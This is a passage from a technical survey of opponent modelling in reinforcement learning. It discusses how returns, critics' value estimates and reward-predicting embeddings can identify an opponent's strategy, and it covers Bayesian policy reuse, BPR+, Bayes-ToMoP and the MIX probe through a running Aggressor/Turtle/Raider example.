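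The loss of information can be large. In the running example, the type affects the result of a round only through the opponent's action. Starting from equal priors, seeing one action removes 70% of the uncertainty about the type on average, while seeing only whether Counter won removes 1.3%.

However, the inequality limits how much information is present, not how easily a program can use it. A small classifier with little training data may extract little from a long history. It might do better with the output of a critic trained on millions of games, because the critic's weights already encode which histories lead to high returns. If the critic has a memory, its value estimate can also add information to a component that sees only the current observation.

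More information about the opponent does not guarantee better play. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) measured the mutual information between the opponent's identity and embeddings built from the agent's own local information. The embeddings depended on the opponent's identity, but agents whose embeddings contained more information about it did not consistently earn higher returns.

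### How much slower results are than actions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to estimate detection delays also shows how quickly the agent can separate two types. Suppose the opponent is an Aggressor. The table gives the approximate number of rounds before the evidence favours the Aggressor by 100 to 1 over each alternative:

| What the agent sees | Against Turtle | Against Raider |
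|---|---|---|
| The opponent's actions | 6 | 1 |
| Results with Counter | 70 | Never |
| Results with Press | 69 | 1,440 |
| Results with Guard | 630 | 18 |

On average, an action gives 0.83 nats of evidence for the Aggressor over the Turtle, and a result with Counter gives 0.065. Results therefore separate these two types about 13 times more slowly than actions do.

If an Aggressor switches to playing as a Turtle, an agent that sees only its results with Counter takes about 69 rounds to detect the change at the same threshold. It misses out on about 12 wins in that time, compared with about one if it can see the opponent's actions. A better detector would not help much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites a classical theorem showing that no detector can make this kind of delay much shorter if false alarms have to be rare.

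The table also shows that the agent's own policy determines what it can learn from its results. Press and Counter separate the Aggressor from the Turtle about equally well. Guard takes nine times as long because its win rates against them, 0.48 and 0.42, are close.

### Types that produce the same results

When the agent plays Counter, its win rate is 0.64 against both the Aggressor and the Raider, so its results cannot distinguish them, even though the best response to the Raider is Guard. More rounds with Counter or a more accurate critic would not help. After two wins and then a loss, for example, the agent assigns both opponents the same probability.

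This problem arises only when the agent relies on results, since an agent that saw a single raid would know it faced a Raider. Some opponents are harder to tell apart, even for an agent that uses everything it observes. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls two opponent strategies observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything the learner could observe, given its own choices. As Ganzfried notes, a player also never learns what the opponent would have done in situations the game did not reach. This is why Tit-for-Tat and Bully looked the same to an agent that always defected.

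The agent has to try another policy to tell the Aggressor from the Raider by results. Press is almost useless for this because its win rates against them are 0.46 and 0.50. Guard's win rates are 0.48 against the Aggressor and 0.80 against the Raider, so the agent can tell them apart in about 18 rounds of Guard. If the opponent is an Aggressor, playing Guard reduces the agent's expected wins by 0.16 per round, or about three over those rounds. If it is a Raider, an agent that never tries Guard loses 0.16 expected wins in every round of the match.

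With the beliefs in the example after win, win, loss, the experiment lowers the expected win rate only slightly, from 0.590 with Counter to 0.579 with Guard. The possible loss against an Aggressor and the possible gain against a Raider are equally large and equally likely, so they cancel out and the difference comes from the Turtle. But an agent that always follows the policy with the highest current value will still play Counter, for the same reason that an agent using Q-Mixing does not scout.

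### Other reasons for a value to change

A value estimate may fall because the agent has moved into a worse position, whatever the opponent's type. In many games, value varies much more between good and bad positions than between two opponents. Temporal-difference errors are less affected by this than raw values, because they compare the result of each step with what the critic predicted from that position. They still include luck, such as the cards dealt in poker.

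A change in the agent's own policy can also be mistaken for a change in the opponent. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) notes that a change of policy can change the value function even when the environment stays the same, so a critic has to keep updating its estimates while the agent learns. In the running example, switching from Counter to Press against an Aggressor lowers the win rate from 0.64 to 0.46. The win rate falls by the same amount if the agent keeps playing Counter and the Aggressor becomes a Turtle.

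Exploration causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Schulman and colleagues show that with exact values, the mean error after an action equals that action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. An agent that normally plays Counter and tries Guard against an Aggressor will therefore get a mean error of −0.16, close to the −0.18 that a Turtle would cause. The agent can remove this effect by comparing the result with the value of the action it took, Q(s, a), instead of V(s).

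Temporal-difference errors are similarly ambiguous when used to detect anomalies. *DeepADMR* (2023) computes the error while a trained program routes messages through a wireless network of moving devices. A large error means either the next state or the reward differed from those in training. The error alone does not show which changed, or why.

### How accurate are critics?

The critic may also be wrong. Even in the running example, an error of 0.02 in the value would change the inferred probability of a Turtle by 0.11, more than any of the three results changed it. An unfamiliar opponent makes such errors more likely, because it can lead the game into positions that were rare in the critic's training. A large temporal-difference error may then show only that the position is new.

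Researchers can rarely measure a critic's error directly because they don't know the true values. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, avoided this problem by using games that a perfect solver can evaluate. They tested critics on 1,500 positions from Connect Four and 445 from 7-by-7 Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. One critic learned by approximate value iteration, which updates each position's value from the best position one move ahead. The other was part of their version of AlphaZero, which chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search and trains its critic on the results of games against itself.

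With the same number of training examples, approximate value iteration produced a more accurate critic than AlphaZero in both games, even when AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move. A program that used the more accurate critic to look one move ahead beat AlphaZero in Hex, with an average score of 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. It lost slightly in Connect Four, with a score of −0.09, so a more accurate critic did not always lead to stronger play.

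Strong play does not show that a critic is accurate either. Boige and colleagues point out that if every value were wrong by the same amount, the program would still choose the best move. A constant error c would also shift each temporal-difference error by only (1 − γ)c until the last step of the game, where the shift would be the full c. But it would make any belief inferred from the values themselves wrong throughout the game.

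These results do not show how accurately a critic can predict returns against a particular opponent type. The solver calculates values for perfect play by both sides, whereas AlphaZero's critic learned from games between two imperfect players that sometimes explored at random. Some of its measured error may therefore be correct information about the opponent it trained against. AlphaZero's error fell as its search budget increased, which fits this explanation because more search brings both players closer to perfect play. But more search could also have reduced the error by making the training results less noisy. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the critic's predictions with the average results of many games between the same two imperfect players.

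### What the signal is good for

The strongest reason to use value estimates is that they require neither labels for the opponent's type nor access to its actions. *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) trains an opponent model without the opponent's observations and actions, which LIAM needs. The agent's policy takes the model's predictions as input, and a critic evaluates the resulting actions by estimating the whole distribution of returns. Training can then adjust the model through its effect on those actions. This procedure doesn't force the predictions to match the opponent's real actions, so a model could help the agent and still predict the opponent poorly.

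Rewards alone can also reveal that something has changed. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) looks for changes in an agent's environment by comparing recent rewards with earlier ones. It then measures the size of any change it finds by how much the action-values differ before and after. The paper argues that if the agent's policy and starting conditions stay fixed, any change in the environment affects the agent's experience. But the rewards can stay the same, as they would for an agent playing Counter if its opponent changed from an Aggressor to a Raider.

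Differences between opponents that have no effect on the agent's return also have no effect on its values. Suppose a fourth type in the running example has the Aggressor's action probabilities but always attacks from the left, and the direction makes no difference to who wins. An action model that includes direction has to learn this habit, and a classifier would count the new type as a separate opponent. Every policy has the same value against both types, so a critic would not distinguish them, and this would not reduce the agent's return. By contrast, a rare action with serious consequences produces a large temporal-difference error. Tang and colleagues' supervised model missed actions of this kind.

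An agent can safely ignore the difference between two types only if the same response is best against both. It cannot tell whether this is so from the value of its current policy, because Counter earns the same against an Aggressor and a Raider. It could tell from the values of all three policies, but it can learn those only by playing each policy against both types, in training or during the match.

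## Methods that identify opponents from returns and values

An agent's own rewards can carry information about its opponent in four forms. They differ in how much they contain and how noisy they are, so evidence about one may not apply to the others:

| Signal | What it is | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Realised return | The reward the agent actually collected | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
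| Surprise | The return minus the predicted value | +0.36 if Counter wins when the critic predicted 0.64 |
| Return-trained embedding | A vector inside a network trained to predict returns | Several numbers, which could differ between an Aggressor and a Raider |
| Critic's output | One predicted return | 0.59 after two wins and a loss with Counter |

Returns and surprises come from actual play, so they include luck. A critic's output excludes luck but reduces everything the critic has inferred to a single average. An embedding can hold more information than that average, so two opponents with the same expected return can still have different embeddings.

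### Bayesian policy reuse

Most methods that identify opponents from realised returns are descended from Bayesian policy reuse, which Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy introduced in *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015). It is meant for an agent that has a library of trained policies but only a few attempts at an unfamiliar task. Later researchers replaced the tasks with opponents. The method has three steps:

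1. Before play, the agent tries every policy π in its library against every type k and records the distribution of returns, P(U | k, π).
2. In each episode, it uses its current belief β to choose a policy, then plays that policy to the end.
3. It observes the return U and updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

β′(k) = β(k) P(U | k, π) / Σⱼ β(j) P(U | j, π)

The update is the same as for actions, except that belief in each type rises or falls according to how probable the return is under that type.

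The table of returns lets the agent learn about all its policies by playing one. Rosman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot golfer that has four clubs, can't judge distances, and has practised on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. On a 179-yard hole, it overshoots by 35 yards with its longest club. Of the practice holes, the 170-yard one is the most likely to produce that result, so the robot changes to the best club for 170 yards, which is also the best for 179.

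In the running example, the table of win rates is all the agent needs, because every round ends in a win or a loss. If it starts with equal priors and plays Guard three times, its belief might develop like this:

| Results so far | Aggressor | Turtle | Raider | Best policy for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Counter (0.58) |
| Win | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.47 | Guard (0.62) |
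| Win, win | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.61 | Guard (0.67) |
| Win, win, loss | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | Counter (0.59) |

Guard loses to a Raider only 20% of the time, so one loss undoes most of the effect of the two wins.

Rosman and colleagues also define the types by returns, so two tasks are of the same type if every policy in the library earns nearly the same return on both. The Aggressor and the Raider are different types because Guard earns a much higher return against the Raider, even though an agent can't distinguish them from its returns with Counter. The table also takes much more work to build as the library grows, since 68 policies and 68 types require 4,624 return distributions.

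### Choosing policies that are also informative

The simplest selection rule is to play the policy with the highest expected return and occasionally pick one at random. Thompson sampling is another option. Rosman and colleagues also tested rules that account for what the agent might learn.

Under the expected improvement rule, the agent picks the policy most likely to beat the highest expected return under its current belief. This leads it to explore policies whose returns vary widely. In the running example, though, beating 0.58 means winning, so the agent picks Counter, as a greedy agent would.

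Under the knowledge-gradient rule, the agent estimates how much a policy's result would improve its next choice, multiplies this by the number of rounds left, and adds the product to the policy's expected return. With equal priors, trying Guard first lowers expected wins by 0.013 in that round and raises them by 0.011 in each later round, so the agent picks Guard if at least two more rounds follow.

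Rosman and colleagues compared the rules for choosing a policy in a simulated wildlife reserve, where a base station sends out a drone to find poachers in one of 68 places. Each place was treated as a type and had its own search policy. Expected improvement settled fastest, while Thompson sampling, the knowledge gradient and a rule that rewards reducing uncertainty all settled within about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the 68 needed to try every policy. A standard bandit algorithm was slower than expected improvement because it learned about only one policy per episode. The signal was a noisy score that rose as the drone got closer to the poachers, so it contained far more information than a win or a loss.

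### What is lost by adding up the rewards

An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, so it does not show when or where each one was received. Rosman and colleagues measured the effect of losing this information with a simulated telephone service that had to find which of 20 language models suited a caller. They compared beliefs updated from the sequence of states, from the individual rewards and from the total reward. Regret was highest with the total and lowest with the states, which is unsurprising because they had designed the task to make the total the least informative signal. The more useful result is that all three versions eventually reached zero regret, even the one that used only the total.

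Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model*, found a large difference between updating an agent's belief at every step and updating it only from the return of each episode. They tested five control tasks, none of which involved opponents. Their agent updates its belief from its state, its action and what followed. In a navigation task with four possible goals, it averaged a return of −55 over ten episodes, compared with −193 for the version that used only episode returns. The goals changed only the rewards, and the agent's only signal was the reward for each state and action. The extra information therefore came from knowing where each reward occurred. Some of the gain must also have come from changing policy sooner, because their agent could do so at every step while the other had to wait for the episode to end.

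The step-by-step version uses a richer signal but needs enough data to model it. In a pole-balancing task, it averaged 72 when it learned each task from 100 samples, below the return-based version's 95, but it averaged 98 with 200 samples. For a simulated four-legged robot, it needed 10,000 samples to outperform the return-based version.

### BPR+ against switching opponents

BPR+, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues built for opponents that switch strategies, treats each opponent strategy as a type and updates its belief about the current type from the reward after every round. If recent rewards have been improbable under every known strategy for several rounds, it treats the opponent's strategy as new. It then explores, learns a model of the new strategy and computes a best response. It fills in the missing entries of the return table by simulating matches between its policies and its opponent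 models.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested BPR+ in prisoner's dilemma matches of 100 rounds, with one switch halfway through. BPR+ knew all three possible strategies but not when the switch would come. The table gives average rewards per round, including those of a version of MDP-CL that also knew the strategies:

| Opponent's switch | Perfect agent | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration | MDP-CL |
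|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to Tit-for-Tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Bully | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| Average over six switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

BPR+ detected the opponent's switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully within three rounds, while MDP-CL took more than 30. Shadowing hid the switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat unless BPR+ used drift exploration, which slightly reduced its rewards in the other cases.

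BPR+ took much longer to learn a response to a new strategy than to recognise a familiar one. In another test, BPR+ could already recognise Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, and the opponent switched to Bully at round 100. BPR+ finished learning a response at about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, BPR+ had the right response again in about three rounds.

Rewards are unusually informative in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates earns 3 or 0 and an agent that defects earns 4 or 1, so the agent can infer the opponent's action from its own reward. BPR+ therefore had the same information as if it had observed the opponent's actions, and its three-round detection times may not carry over to games where rewards also depend on chance.

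For comparison, *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers) updates a similar belief directly from the opponent's actions. The agent also expects the opponent to switch at a certain rate, and shifts its belief back towards the prior when a switch is due. In a small grid game, it eventually earned rewards at about the same rate as an agent that always knew its opponent, although it started with the correct assumption that switches came about ten games apart.

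### Deep BPR+ adds a model of the opponent's actions

Returns alone can leave several types equally likely. Zheng, Meng and colleagues, in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, give the example of a cooperative game in which each of the agent's policies works with only one partner policy and every mismatch earns zero. After a mismatch, the agent can rule out one partner policy, but the others explain the zero equally well. With ten partner policies, the agent could fail nine times before it knew which one it faced.

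Their system, Deep BPR+, also trains a neural network to predict the opponent's current actions. It compares this estimate, μ̂, with a stored model μ̂ₖ of each known type and gives the type a score:

p(k) = Σⱼ D(μ̂, μ̂ⱼ) / D(μ̂, μ̂ₖ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the score is high when the opponent's recent play resembles type k. The new belief is proportional to

p(k) P(U | k, π) β(k)

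If the agent plays Counter against a Raider, the middle term is the same for the Raider and Aggressor types, but the opponent's raids give the Raider type a much higher score.

Zheng and colleagues multiply the score by the probability of the return because they treat the two as independent, although the opponent's actions help determine the return. In the running example, the result adds no information about the opponent's type once the action is known, so multiplying counts some of the evidence twice. The belief may still favour the right type, but with too much confidence.

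Deep BPR+ also combines the agent's responses into one network with shared early layers. When the agent meets a new opponent, it starts learning from those layers instead of from scratch.

### Opponents that reason about the agent

BPR+ and Deep BPR+ assume that the opponent switches policies for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) considers an opponent that also uses Bayesian policy reuse. Its algorithm, Bayes-ToMoP, keeps an ordinary belief β about the opponent's policy and a second about which policy the opponent expects from the agent. It can update both from game results, because in a zero-sum game the opponent's return is the negative of the agent's.

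From the second belief, Bayes-ToMoP predicts the policy ĵ that the opponent will choose next. It then combines the prediction with its ordinary belief:

β̃(j) = (1 − c) β(j) + c if j = ĵ

β̃(j) = (1 − c) β(j) otherwise

The weight c is the agent's confidence that the opponent is reasoning about it. This confidence rises when the agent's recent win rate improves and falls when it drops. With Yang and colleagues' settings, one improvement raises c from 0.3 to 0.79.

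Suppose an agent in the running example has been playing Counter and assigns an 80% probability to facing an Aggressor and 20% to facing a Turtle. An opponent that expects Counter should play as a Turtle. With c at 0.79, the combined belief in the Turtle is 0.21 × 0.2 + 0.79, or about 0.83, so the agent switches to Press.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in soccer on a 7-by-7 grid with six handwritten opponent policies. The table gives win rates, and the first column of results is for an opponent that uses Bayesian policy reuse:

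| Agent | Against Bayesian policy reuse | Against switches between fixed policies | Against switches between both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Using returns alone, Bayesian policy reuse won almost every game against an opponent that switched between six fixed policies. The action model in Deep BPR+ added nothing there, evidently because the returns differed enough to tell the policies apart. The action model did help against an opponent that itself used Bayesian policy reuse, but Bayes-ToMoP did much better by predicting that opponent's reasoning. Bayes-ToMoP responded slightly more slowly to the fixed policies because it first had to detect that the opponent wasn't reasoning about it.

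These win rates depend on Bayes-ToMoP having an accurate model of its opponent. The model included every policy the opponent could choose and how each performed against Bayes-ToMoP's own policies, and the most sophisticated opponent reasoned exactly as the model assumed.

Yang and colleagues also present a theorem that Bayes-ToMoP identifies any opponent policy on its list with probability one. Their proof assumes that belief in the true policy keeps rising, although they acknowledge that two types can make a return equally likely. The belief can then stop changing, as it can when an agent keeps playing Counter against a Raider. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that the agent keeps playing policies whose returns distinguish the types.

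### Estimating winnings without naming a type

An agent can also model its opponent implicitly, by estimating how well each of its own responses is doing instead of identifying the opponent's type. The poker agent that Johanson and colleagues tested in 2007 did this with four responses. Bard, Johanson and colleagues developed the approach in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013). Their agent prepares a portfolio of robust responses in advance, then estimates during the match how much each would win against the current opponent.

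The obvious difficulty is that the agent only sees results for the response it is playing. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can estimate the others from the same hands. If the agent followed policy π in a hand and earned G, its estimate for another response πᵢ is

Û(πᵢ) = G × Πₜ [πᵢ(aₜ | xₜ) / π(aₜ | xₜ)]

The product covers the agent's own decisions in that hand. The probabilities of the cards and the opponent's actions are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the agent doesn't need to know them. The estimate is correct on average if π has some chance of taking every action that πᵢ might take. It becomes very noisy when the two policies often differ, and it still varies with the cards dealt.

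An agent that estimates each policy's return directly doesn't need a list of opponent types, so it can work against an opponent unlike any it has met. An agent using Bayesian policy reuse can learn more from each result if the opponent is on its list. A few losses with the Guard policy make a Raider opponent unlikely, which lowers Guard's expected return in every later round and raises that of the Press policy. Without a table of types, the agent can learn about Press from losses with Guard only to the extent that the two policies sometimes take the same actions.

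### Surprise when the opponent's actions are hidden

An agent can detect that its opponent has changed, though not what it has changed to, when its returns fall below its predictions. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* uses this signal for an agent that sees the state of the game and its own rewards but never the opponent's actions. The algorithm keeps a deliberately optimistic value estimate V for each state. After every episode, it adds the shortfall V(s₁) − G to a running total, where s₁ is the first state and G is the episode's total reward. Against a fixed opponent, this total grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. If it grows much faster, the algorithm discards what it has learned and starts again.

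Unlike DriftER and SAM, this test needs only values and rewards, so it can't detect a change that leaves the agent's return the same.

The paper also proves how small the agent's regret can be with so little information. The answer depends on what the agent's total reward is compared with:

| Comparison | Regret after K episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Best fixed policy in hindsight | In the worst case, at least √(2ᴴK) or K, whichever is smaller |
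| Value of the game | Earlier algorithm: at most K^(2/3) |
| Value of the game if the opponent can use only the policies it actually used | New algorithm: at most √K + (CK)^(1/3) or √(LK), whichever is smaller |

If an episode has H = 20 steps, 2ᴴ is about a million, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret against the best fixed policy will start to shrink until it has played roughly a million episodes. The paper therefore uses a weaker comparison, which it calls empirical Nash-value regret.

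In the running example, this comparison gives the agent a target of 0.55 wins per round if the opponent has played as both an Aggressor and a Turtle, and 0.64 if it has played only as an Aggressor. The target is also 0.64 if the opponent has played as both an Aggressor and a Raider, because that is the most any one policy can guarantee against both. The agent can meet this target by always playing Counter, without learning that Guard would win 80% of the time against the Raider. The guarantee therefore requires the agent to play safely against every type the opponent has used, but not to identify which type it is facing.

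C measures the total distance of the opponent's policies from a single fixed mixture, and L is the number of policies it uses in turn. Against a fixed opponent, C is zero and the regret over K episodes is at most about √K, so halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many episodes. In the worst case, C grows in proportion to K and the regret bound rises to K^(2/3), so halving the bound on average regret takes eight times as many. Nobody has shown whether K^(2/3) is the best possible, since the strongest lower bound so far is √K.

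A version of the result covers opponents that adapt to the agent, but the theorems assume that both players see the full state and that neither changes policy during an episode.

### MIX: embeddings that predict the agent's future rewards

MIX, the four-encoder system that Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues published in May 2026, provides the most direct recent evidence that return prediction captures information about opponents. One encoder learns to predict Rₜ, the sum of the agent's next n rewards, where n is between 2 and 10 depending on the game. At each step, it reads the agent's observation and previous action, combines them with its memory of earlier steps, and outputs an embedding zₜ.

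Instead of predicting Rₜ as a number, the encoder learns to match each embedding with the return that followed it. The loss is

L = −E log [ exp(f(zₜ, Rₜ) / δ) / Σⱼ exp(f(zₜ, Rⱼ) / δ) ]

Here f measures the similarity between an embedding and a return, and j indexes the steps in the training batch. The loss has the same form as CLAM's, and δ plays the same role, but MIX pairs an embedding with a return instead of pairing two windows from the same episode. Minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the embedding and the return.

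Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues justify this objective with a bound on the agent's uncertainty about its full discounted return G. Write Ent for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, o for the current observation, and r₁…rₙ for the next n rewards. Then

Ent(G | o, z) ≤ Ent(r₁…rₙ) − I(z; r₁…rₙ) + C

C is now the remaining uncertainty about rewards after step n, which doesn't depend on z. The proof splits G into the next n rewards and the rest. The uncertainty about G is at most the sum of the uncertainties about these two parts, and the discounted total of the next n rewards can't be more uncertain than the individual rewards. The bound gets lower as the embedding provides more information about those rewards.

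The bound has no term for the opponent, so an embedding that recorded only whether the agent was in a good position could also lower it, even if the agent's observation already made that obvious. Experiments would have to show whether the embedding also captures the opponent's identity.

The experiments covered four games:

| Game | What the agent sees | Opponents | Best average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
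| Kuhn poker | Its own card and the betting, plus the opponent's last card when a new hand begins | Six scripted strategies | MIX and LIAM |
| Predator and prey | Predators only at close range | Trained teams of three predators | Mostly MIX |
| Foraging | Everything | A trained forager | MIX, sometimes matched by OMG |
| Football | Everything | Six players controlled by the game's built-in program | MIX |

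Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained the predators and foragers in sets with different amounts of variety, and MIX's advantage was largest against the most varied sets. Results against new opponents in the first three games were similar but noisier. OMG, which predicts future states of the game, did slightly better than MIX against the least varied new foragers.

### What the MIX probe recovered

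Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested whether the reward-predicting embedding zₜ contained the opponent's identity. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to identify the opponent from zₜ, using 1,600 episodes for training and another 400 for testing. They left out football, where every opponent ran the same program.

An untrained recurrent network also mixes past observations in ways that a classifier can use, so the researchers ran the same test on an encoder with the same architecture and random weights. In all three games, the trained encoder's embedding identified the opponent well above chance and more accurately than the random encoder's. In Kuhn poker, the random encoder stayed close to chance, so almost all the recoverable information came from training. The combined embedding from all four encoders also passed the test.

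The classifier read an embedding of 8 numbers in Kuhn poker and 20 in the other two games, not a single value. Besides the agent's rewards, the encoder's input included every move the opponent made in foraging, and the opponent's bets and, later, its cards in Kuhn poker. The probe therefore shows that an encoder trained to predict returns keeps information about the opponent that is present in its observations, but not that an agent could identify the opponent from returns. The classifier also had labelled examples of the same opponents it was tested on, so the result doesn't extend to new ones.

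Knowing the opponent's identity does not ensure good play either. In Kuhn poker, an agent that received only the reward-predicting embedding did poorly, even though the probe could identify its opponent. Agents with embeddings trained to predict the opponent's observations or future states did better, probably because these embeddings helped them infer the hidden card.

### Which parts of MIX mattered

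The reward-predicting embedding was the best of the four single embeddings in the predator-and-prey and foraging games. Each of the four did badly in at least one game. The full mixture matched or beat the best single embedding in every game except Kuhn poker, where it did slightly worse.

The choice of loss also mattered. When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained the encoder to predict Rₜ by minimising squared error, as critics usually do, the agent earned noticeably less reward in the predator-and-prey game. Predicting the whole sequence of rewards instead of their sum raised the average reward only slightly. The sum therefore seems to have contained most of the information the policy needed, although training with squared error extracted it poorly. Because this test measured the agent's rewards, it doesn't show whether a squared-error encoder would also be worse at identifying opponents.

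In other tests of how it combines its encoders, MIX beat versions that trained one large encoder on all four targets, joined the four embeddings end to end, or chose a single embedding at each step. It also kept its lead when the researchers matched parameter counts, either by enlarging the competing systems or by shrinking MIX.

The researchers also measured how strongly each encoder influenced the combined embedding. The reward-predicting encoder had the most influence in two of the four games. All four encoders contributed in every game, with each generally accounting for 10 to 45% of the total.

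### A critic's output on its own

Neither the MIX experiments nor those with Bayesian policy reuse test whether a critic's scalar output can identify the opponent. A critic outputs a single prediction, whereas Bayesian policy reuse compares past returns with a table for each opponent type, and MIX provides a vector.

The MIX probe would need only small changes to test this. Researchers could train a critic with memory against a mixture of opponents, freeze it, and give a classifier only its current output. They could then give the classifier the critic's last several outputs, its internal embedding, and the opponent's actions in turn, to measure how much information is lost at each step. Since values also depend on the position, the test should compare a classifier given only the position with one also given the value. A critic without memory would be a useful control, because its output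 can't add information beyond the position.
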